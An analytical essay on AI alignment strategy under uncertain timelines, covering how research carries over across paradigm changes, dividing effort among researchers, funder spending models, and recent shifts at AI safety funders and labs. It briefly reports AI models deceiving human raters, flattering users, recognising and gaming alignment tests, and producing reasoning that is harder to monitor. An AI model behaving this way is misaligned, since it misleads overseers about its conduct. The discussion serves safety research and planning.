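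Recent results are hard to reconcile with a low ceiling on what these models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Both claims are OpenAI's own. Mathematics has many written examples and checkable answers, so success there is weaker evidence about tasks that lack both.

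In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems, with help from Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI still cannot drive everywhere without help despite billions of hours of data. One critic answered that the teenager has also had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers.

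LeCun is probably right that people learn physical skills with far less practice than AI does. But AI could be transformative in Ord's sense without matching people at everything. A system that doubled the rate of technological progress would qualify even if it could not drive a car, so the driving example is better evidence about human-level AI than about transformative AI.

Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he drops the word because a system can keep improving in some ways without ever matching people in others, as chess programs do. He says the models can now do more than he would have guessed. He still thinks they struggle more as a task moves further from their training data, and he still expects a different paradigm.

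A discussion of the interview suggests a way to test this. One reader imagined a million copies of a future Claude model working for a week each, with the next model learning from their experience. Knowledge would accumulate across models as it does across human generations. Byrnes replied that the copies would make mistakes, the next model would confidently learn them, and the errors would grow with each round. Another reader thought the copies could avoid this by running experiments and having people review the results, so that the next model learned only from work that had passed a check.

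Byrnes's main objection will look weak if models trained on their own checked work keep improving in areas where nobody has written much. But if they improve only where a computer can check the answers, he may be right about all other areas. On present evidence, if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, today's methods seem the most likely source, perhaps with additions such as better memory. The case for this is much weaker if it arrives in the 2040s.

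AI's success in mathematics could also make today's training methods obsolete sooner. Byrnes once used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had found, and suggested that the algorithm behind intelligence might be similar. If the claimed proof is correct, AI may be better than he expected at finding such ideas, including ones that could replace the methods used to train it.

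### What has carried over so far

The field has already changed its methods substantially once. In the mid-2010s, many alignment researchers studied agents that learned to play games or control simulated robots through reinforcement learning, with no pretraining on text. Some of their work is still in use.

In 2017, Christiano and his colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which behaviour they preferred. A separate network learned to predict their answers, and its predictions became the agent's reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The procedure later worked on language models, including one that Christiano's team trained to summarise Reddit posts, and it became a standard part of training chatbots.

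The networks from 2017 are useless today, but the training procedure is still in use, and so is its main problem, which is that the reward depends on what people believe. One simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that people thought it was holding the object. Language models that flatter their users have learned something similar. The 2019 account of scheming has also lasted.

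A tool can also lose value without a change of paradigm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor reliably than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still monitors this reasoning and found Astra better aligned overall, but it concluded that developers also need ways to check alignment that don't depend on what a model writes. This is a problem for plans like Hobbhahn's, which rely heavily on readable reasoning.

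Researchers had expected something like this. In a 2025 paper, several of them, including some at OpenAI, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. A little over a year later, it was still fragile and had become less useful.

Evaluation methods fall somewhere in between. OpenAI could detect the decline only because it had tests it could run on both models. It also checked Astra against methods testers had used to bypass safeguards in earlier models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a test's results can become harder to interpret even if the test still runs. If the flags depend partly on reading a model's reasoning, some of the drop in flags could come from weaker monitoring. Other tests become useless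 because models get too good at them. For example, a score of 98% on FrontierMath leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

How much survives the next change will also depend on what the new method is. The entries below are judgements, not measurements.

| Result | Language models with better memory | World models trained on video | Brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding:* pretraining on human text makes human values easier to teach | Still applies | Uncertain | Probably doesn't apply |
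| *Tool:* a monitor for written reasoning | Works if the reasoning stays readable | Works only if the system writes its reasoning | Works only if the system writes its reasoning |
| *Evaluation:* give the AI a tempting chance to seek power | Needs small changes | Needs a new environment | Needs a new environment and repeated tests as the AI learns |
| *Problem statement:* an AI may behave well only while it expects people to be watching | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |

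Findings about current models are particularly easy to overgeneralize. Forethought contrasts today's models with AI that learns from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. That kind of AI would probably be much harder to teach human goals. Someone who has only studied models pretrained on human text could mistake a benefit of that text for a general fact about AI.

Descriptions of problems last longer than other research, but they may do little to solve those problems. Researchers have known for years that AI might learn to please its supervisors instead of doing what they want, and they still need new methods to prevent this in each generation of models. A project's value therefore depends on more than how long its results last.

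### Whether work for short timelines carries over better

The survival model can also include carry-over. If a result keeps a share *c* of its value each time the paradigm changes, the expected share left after *T* years is

e^(−h(1−c)T).

Keeping half the value at each change has the same effect as making changes half as frequent. If *h* is 10% and *c* is 0.5, a result is expected to keep 61% of its value after ten years, compared with 37% if nothing carries over.

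In the earlier worked example, work on current models kept 90%, 50% and 20% of its value in short, medium and long timelines. If those timelines mean arrival in 3, 10 and 25 years, setting *h* to 7% and the carry-over *c* to zero gives similar figures of 81%, 50% and 17%. After dividing by total effort, theory is the better project under the longer timelines if *h*(1 − *c*) is above about 8.5%. To stay ahead there, work on current models needs a carry-over of only about 15% if *h* is 10%, but nearly 60% if *h* is 20%. Under the shorter timelines, theory is better only if *h*(1 − *c*) is above about 43%, which would mean a complete change of methods every two or three years with nothing carried over.

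Greenblatt claims that work for short timelines transfers better to long ones than the reverse. This depends on both whether a result will be ready and whether it will still apply. In the worked example, the project on current models is worth 0.81 in short timelines and 0.20 in long ones, so it keeps about a quarter of its value when AI arrives late. The theory project is worth 0.72 in long timelines and 0.04 in short ones, so it keeps about a twentieth when AI arrives early. This supports Greenblatt's claim, but only because the theory usually isn't finished by the time AI arrives early. When it is finished, it applies equally well in short and long timelines.

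His claim is therefore plausible for a theory that is useless until someone completes it. The claim is much less plausible for theoretical work that is useful early, such as a clear description of a problem, and for practical work that depends on one feature of current models. The human-feedback method fits his claim well, while monitoring of written reasoning fits it less well. Neither example can settle whether he is right, because people remember successful methods and forget most of the others.

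A fairer test would start with a random sample of alignment papers from before 2020, so that it included forgotten ones. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would sort the papers by whether their methods depended on the AI of the time. Other reviewers would then check whether anyone still uses each result, whether it works on a current model, and whether it led to something that does. If 40% of results carried over in one group and 20% in the other, the study would need about 80 papers in each group to detect the difference. It would cover only one change of paradigm, but the field has not yet measured any.

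Companies could also learn how quickly safeguards decay within a paradigm by running old ones, unchanged, on every new model and publishing the results. Small differences in the rate of decay compound. If a new generation comes out each year, a safeguard that keeps 95% of its effect each time still has about 60% after ten years, while one that keeps 80% has about 11%. Researchers could predict these figures when they publish a method, and within a few years the accuracy of their predictions would show whether anyone can tell in advance which work will last.

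## How to divide effort across short and long timelines

Different researchers in a field of hundreds can prepare for different AI timelines, so the field doesn't have to agree on how long today's methods will last. Whether it should spread its effort this way depends mainly on how quickly the returns to each kind of work diminish.

### When a mixture has the highest expected value

Suppose *N* researchers divide themselves among several scenarios. Each scenario has a probability *p*, and *x* researchers prepare for it. If returns are linear, each researcher adds the same amount, *v*, however many others work on that scenario. The expected value is then Σ *pvx*, which is largest when everyone prepares for the scenario with the highest *pv*.

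If returns are logarithmic and success is equally valuable in every scenario, the field should maximise

Σ p log x.

One more researcher then adds about *p*/*x*. If *p*/*x* is higher in one scenario than in another, moving someone there raises the total, so the best division makes it equal everywhere. This happens when each scenario's share of the researchers equals its probability:

x = pN.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 800 are preparing for short timelines, which have a probability of 0.3, and 200 are preparing for long timelines, which have a probability of 0.7. The next researcher would add 0.7/200 = 0.0035 by preparing for long timelines and 0.3/800 = 0.000375 by preparing for short ones, so they would do about nine times as much good on long timelines. If 200 people were preparing for short timelines and 800 for long ones, the next researcher would do about 1.7 times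 as much good on short timelines.

| Researchers on short timelines | Researchers on long timelines | Where the next one adds more | Size of an ideally divided field that would do as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | Long, by a factor of 9.3 | 560 |
| 500 | 500 | Long, by a factor of 2.3 | 920 |
| 300 | 700 | Equal | 1,000 |
| 200 | 800 | Short, by a factor of 1.7 | 970 |

The 800–200 split wastes the work of about 440 people, while an even split wastes the work of about 80. The field can therefore do without exact probabilities, as long as it doesn't nearly abandon a likely scenario.

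A compromise also loses little when people disagree about timelines. Ord's distribution, interpolated as before, gives short, medium and long timelines probabilities of about 0.20, 0.34 and 0.46. Greenblatt's forecast, which is for the full automation of AI research, gives about 0.50, 0.36 and 0.14. If Ord is right, 1,000 researchers divided in proportion to Greenblatt's probabilities do as much good as 710 divided in proportion to Ord's. If Greenblatt is right, 1,000 divided by Ord's probabilities do as much good as 730 divided by Greenblatt's. Whichever forecast is right, 1,000 researchers divided by the average of the two do as much good as at least 920 divided ideally.

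Taken literally, the formula implies that putting no effort into a scenario is infinitely bad, however unlikely the scenario is. But if no work started today could help with AI that arrives in three months, nobody should prepare for that scenario.

With logarithmic returns, assigning 300 researchers to short timelines and 700 to long ones produces a better average result than assigning all 1,000 to long timelines, so even someone indifferent to risk should choose the split. If returns were linear instead, and each researcher did one unit of good if their scenario occurred, assigning everyone to long timelines would produce 700 units on average, while the split would produce 580. A field would then choose the split only if it were risk-averse, meaning willing to accept 120 fewer units on average so that it was never completely unprepared.

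An individual should usually specialise, because one person is too small a part of the field for their own returns to diminish much. Work on long timelines is worth almost the same with 201 researchers as with 200. Skill can also outweigh the present imbalance, so someone who would be ten times as productive on short timelines should keep working on them even when 800 researchers already do and only 200 work on long ones. Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government roles should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

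Individuals have to watch what others are doing. The best division requires only 500 of the 800 people working on short timelines to switch to long ones. If all 800 respond to the ninefold advantage at once, nobody will be left to prepare for AI arriving early.

### Ord's advice on hedging

In a March 2026 essay, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for AI that arrives soon. He directs this advice mainly at governments, universities and civil society. He compares an official who picks a convenient forecast from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way and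 only crude responses are possible.

He gives almost the opposite advice to people who already work on AI risk, since he suspects they may already be betting on AI arriving early. On his distribution, a five-year project loses only about a fifth of its expected value, so he wants the field to include more projects that take at least that long, such as foundational research, doctorates, new organisations and new research fields.

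Ord's own career provides some examples of slow projects that succeeded. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how much slow projects can achieve, but Ord chose to mention successes, and most new organisations achieve far less.

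Ord also thinks the possibility of late arrival should change how people prepare for early arrival. If 2035 comes without transformative AI, those who spent years warning that it was imminent may have lost their credibility. Those who compromised their values to please today's companies and officials may find that different people are in charge. This counts against Greenblatt's view that work on short timelines does little harm if AI arrives late. However, the damage would come mostly from public predictions and political alliances, and much less from research such as building better monitors.

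People disagree about whether the field already puts too much effort into early arrival. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi holds that the field fairly strongly overemphasises plans that help if AGI arrives within ten years. One reader of Ord's essay thought that even people who work on AI risk hedge too little against early arrival. This reader wanted more effort to delay AI and had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. Both could be right, because the field could have too many people on short-timeline alignment research and too few on short-timeline policy. The field counts described earlier can't settle this because they group researchers by subject rather than by the arrival date they are preparing for.

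### Work that can wait and work that cannot

The 800–200 example includes only today's researchers, but many more people will have joined the field if AI arrives late. If these later researchers contribute *y* units of similar work, one more researcher today adds *p*/(*x* + *y*) on long timelines.

If later researchers contribute as much work as today's 1,000, the best division of today's field changes from 300 people on short timelines and 700 on long ones to 600 on short and 400 on long. If they contribute more than the work of about 2,300 people, everyone in today's field should prepare for short timelines. This is the mathematical argument for doing short-timeline work now and leaving long-timeline work until later.

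The case fails for work that later researchers can't do in time, such as the early steps of a theory that takes a long time to develop, or training the people who will teach those researchers. Suppose half the value in the long scenario comes from such work and half from work that can wait, with separate logarithmic returns to each. Then about 540 of today's 1,000 researchers should do the work that can't wait, even if later researchers do plenty of the other kind.

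If only a tenth of the value comes from work that can't wait, the number who should prepare for long timelines falls to about 190, and the other 810 should prepare for short ones. This is nearly the same as the 800–200 split that seemed wasteful when the calculation left out later researchers. Critics who say the field neglects long timelines therefore need to show that the neglected work has to start now, not only that long timelines are likely.

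The imbalance is also less serious if work on short timelines stays useful when AI arrives late. In the earlier worked example, the project on current models kept about a quarter of its value in that case. If this is true of short-timeline work in general, the 800 researchers on short timelines do the equivalent of 200 people's work on long ones. The next researcher then does only about twice as much good by preparing for late arrival as by preparing for early arrival, even if nobody joins the field later.

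### When to spend the money

Funders can save money for later more easily than researchers can save their time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how much a funder should spend each year. It assumes that one funder controls all the money available for reducing AI risk and can spend it on research or on influence over AI developers, and that unspent money grows.

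With *M* for money, *R* for the stock of research, and *s* for spending on each, their preferred settings give

dM/dt = rM − s_research − s_influence

dR/dt = s_research^0.3 − 0.03R.

The exponent of 0.3 represents diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research. The last term means existing research loses about 3% of its value each year, for example because the paradigm changes. Influence follows a similar equation but loses about 25% a year and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

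Research and influence together determine how prepared people are. The chance that AGI goes well is a logistic function of this preparedness, like the success curve discussed earlier. The model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives that year, discounts the results by 2% a year for other catastrophes and similar risks, and adds them up. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

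| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

These figures are the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The bottom row contains ranges because Cook and Corlouer report slightly different numbers in different places. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that the right amount was at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%.

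Funders should spend faster when timelines are shorter, however difficult alignment is. If AGI is likely by 2030, a harder problem is a reason to spend even faster, since there is little time to benefit from saving. If the median estimate for AGI is 2040 or 2050, a harder problem is a reason to save more, because funders' money can grow until they can afford to reach the steep part of the success curve.

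Cook and Corlouer also examined a wager on long timelines, in which a funder expects AGI soon but saves its money for the less likely case that AGI arrives late. In most cases, this was the wrong choice in their model. It was the right choice only when the chance of success now was low, the funder could reach steep gains within a few decades, the discount rate was low, and influence either mattered little or stayed fairly cheap. The reverse wager, spending fast even though AGI will probably arrive late, made sense in some cases where research could not replace influence and influence faded quickly or soon became expensive.

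The finding against betting on long timelines is about money, so it doesn't apply directly to a theorist's time. A funder who saves for 2045 gives up research today, but a theorist who starts a 20-year project is doing research now that may be impossible to buy later at any price. The model behind the finding treats all research as a single stock, so it doesn't distinguish between building a monitor for current models and completing a step in a long proof.

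The 3% annual depreciation rate is probably too low for work on current models. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of the research on language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, which means a loss of about 4–15% a year over the 28 years from 2022. They spread the loss over 38 years instead and then chose a figure at the low end of the resulting range. At 3% a year, 43% of the value survives until 2050, compared with 14% at 7% a year, the rate that fitted the earlier worked example. The 3% rate is easier to defend for research as a whole, which includes general theory and researchers' skills.

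The model's financial assumptions soon became outdated because they included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Without his fortune, the money behind effective altruism had grown by perhaps 6–7% a year since 2015, not the 21% that Cook and Corlouer calculated. They had also tested 5% growth, and the best spending rate was lower but still above the actual rate. The conclusion that funders were spending too slowly is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits that he sometimes spent no more than five minutes choosing one.

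The amount of money mattered more than when it was spent. With medium difficulty and a median of 2040, the best spending plan did about 15% better than spending 4% of capital each year. In the main version of the model, having ten times as much money raised the discounted chance of success from 32% to 67%.

Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their analysis is how it treats other people's research, especially for anyone with long timelines. If universities and companies eventually do most of the work, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. The same problem arises with the later researchers in the field of 1,000, whose work could make an early contribution almost worthless on long timelines or leave its value unchanged.

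### Several funders make the problem a game

A reader who had modelled the problem differently objected to the assumption of a single funder. A funder who controls only part of the money has to consider what other funders will do and how they will react to its choices. The problem then becomes a game, which quickly gets too complicated to solve as one adds realistic details. The reader also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. In one, the value of spending after a warning that AGI is near depended on the unit used to measure money. Cook replied that the main results did not use that part of the model, and that a single funder was a good enough approximation because people working on AI risk share a goal.

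A shared goal doesn't remove the problem if funders have different timelines. Suppose two funders can each support 500 researchers. The first gives short timelines a probability of 0.6 and wants 600 of the 1,000 researchers working on them. The second gives them a probability of 0.2 and wants 200. Both want the field to have a mixture, but neither supports one itself. The first puts all 500 of its researchers on short timelines because that is still fewer than the 600 it wants. The second sees that short timelines already have more than 200 researchers, so it puts all 500 of its own on long timelines.

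### What funders and laboratories have changed

Because a funder may be balancing someone else's budget, its grants alone don't reveal its timelines. Its stated reasons are better evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute opened an international fund of more than £15 million for alignment research in 2025 (*Announcing the Alignment Project*). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the UK government announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The extra money came from new partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Fewer than one in twelve of the more than 800 applications succeeded.

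Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued for the fund when it opened by saying that alignment research was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", DIGIT reports. This is a reason for more alignment research of every kind, and it doesn't favour work on current models over theory. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* asks for contributions from fields as different as cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. The project is evidence of growing concern about the speed of AI, but not of a decision to concentrate on short timelines.

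Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally, had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described its change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses a problem that matters for AGI safety, finds a related task on today's models that gives a measurable result, and tries the simplest methods first.

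One of the DeepMind team's examples is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly on existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They found the most effective pattern by comparing just two prompts. It worked at least as well as patterns from sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate tool meant to break a network's activity into meaningful parts. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 studying sparse autoencoders.

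Timelines were one of the team's reasons, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two others more weight: today's models show more of the behaviour that safety researchers want to study, and the ambitious approach had made disappointing progress. The team wants results within about ten years and particularly values those that come within two to five. But it thinks that research with frequent feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is 20 years away. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of interpretability probably dead because the technical and practical barriers are too great. MIRI, by contrast, cited lack of time as a main reason for giving up on agent foundations.

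One critic of the change argued that looking for results within ten years steers people away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans with quick results. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. Both sides could therefore support a mix of the two approaches and still disagree about which one the next researcher should take.

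Shorter timelines had a more direct effect on Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aims to let people use powerful AI in places such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered £18 million of the programme's original £59 million budget to a single organisation that would develop the necessary machine learning. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency had stopped the selection process.

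David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the programme needed without its help, and he would probably have rejected every applicant. Ammann, who now directs the programme, confirms in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went instead to tools for writing and checking proofs. These tools include theory, particularly a common mathematical language for describing very different kinds of system. Ammann adds that an international agreement to let powerful AI act only through verified safeguards had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

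ARIA responded to faster AI progress by moving money out of machine learning and into a budget that includes theory. The usual argument implies the opposite shift, from theory to machine learning. Faster progress made the agency's own machine-learning work less necessary, because companies would do it anyway. It also made tools for writing proofs more useful, because AI agents could soon use them. Nesov expects AIs that do research to finish theory that people have begun, and ARIA is making a similar bet.

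The example gives only limited support to agent foundations. Much of the money pays for software and ways for people to check an AI's work. The theory is about proving that a system meets its specification, not about what it means for an agent to have a goal. Shorter timelines also made the programme more practical in one respect. To get results sooner, Dalrymple favoured information technology, where feedback is faster, and proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

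Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also says shorter timelines led it to start creating new projects instead of waiting for applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* described this shift in May 2026. Staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help them start quickly. Their examples include a scorecard for AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology for monitoring models' written reasoning or verifying international agreements. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this work because it had too few staff to do both, as it would have preferred.

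Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main funding partner. Each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out this staffing constraint, so a funder could agree that it should spend 20% of its capital and still be unable to find enough good projects.

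The change may also affect which research gets money. When staff start from a list of missing projects, they are most likely to think of work whose use is already clear, such as auditing. An open call lets a theorist propose an unfamiliar idea. If other funders also replace their open calls, the field could shift towards research suited to short timelines even if nobody decides that long ones matter less.
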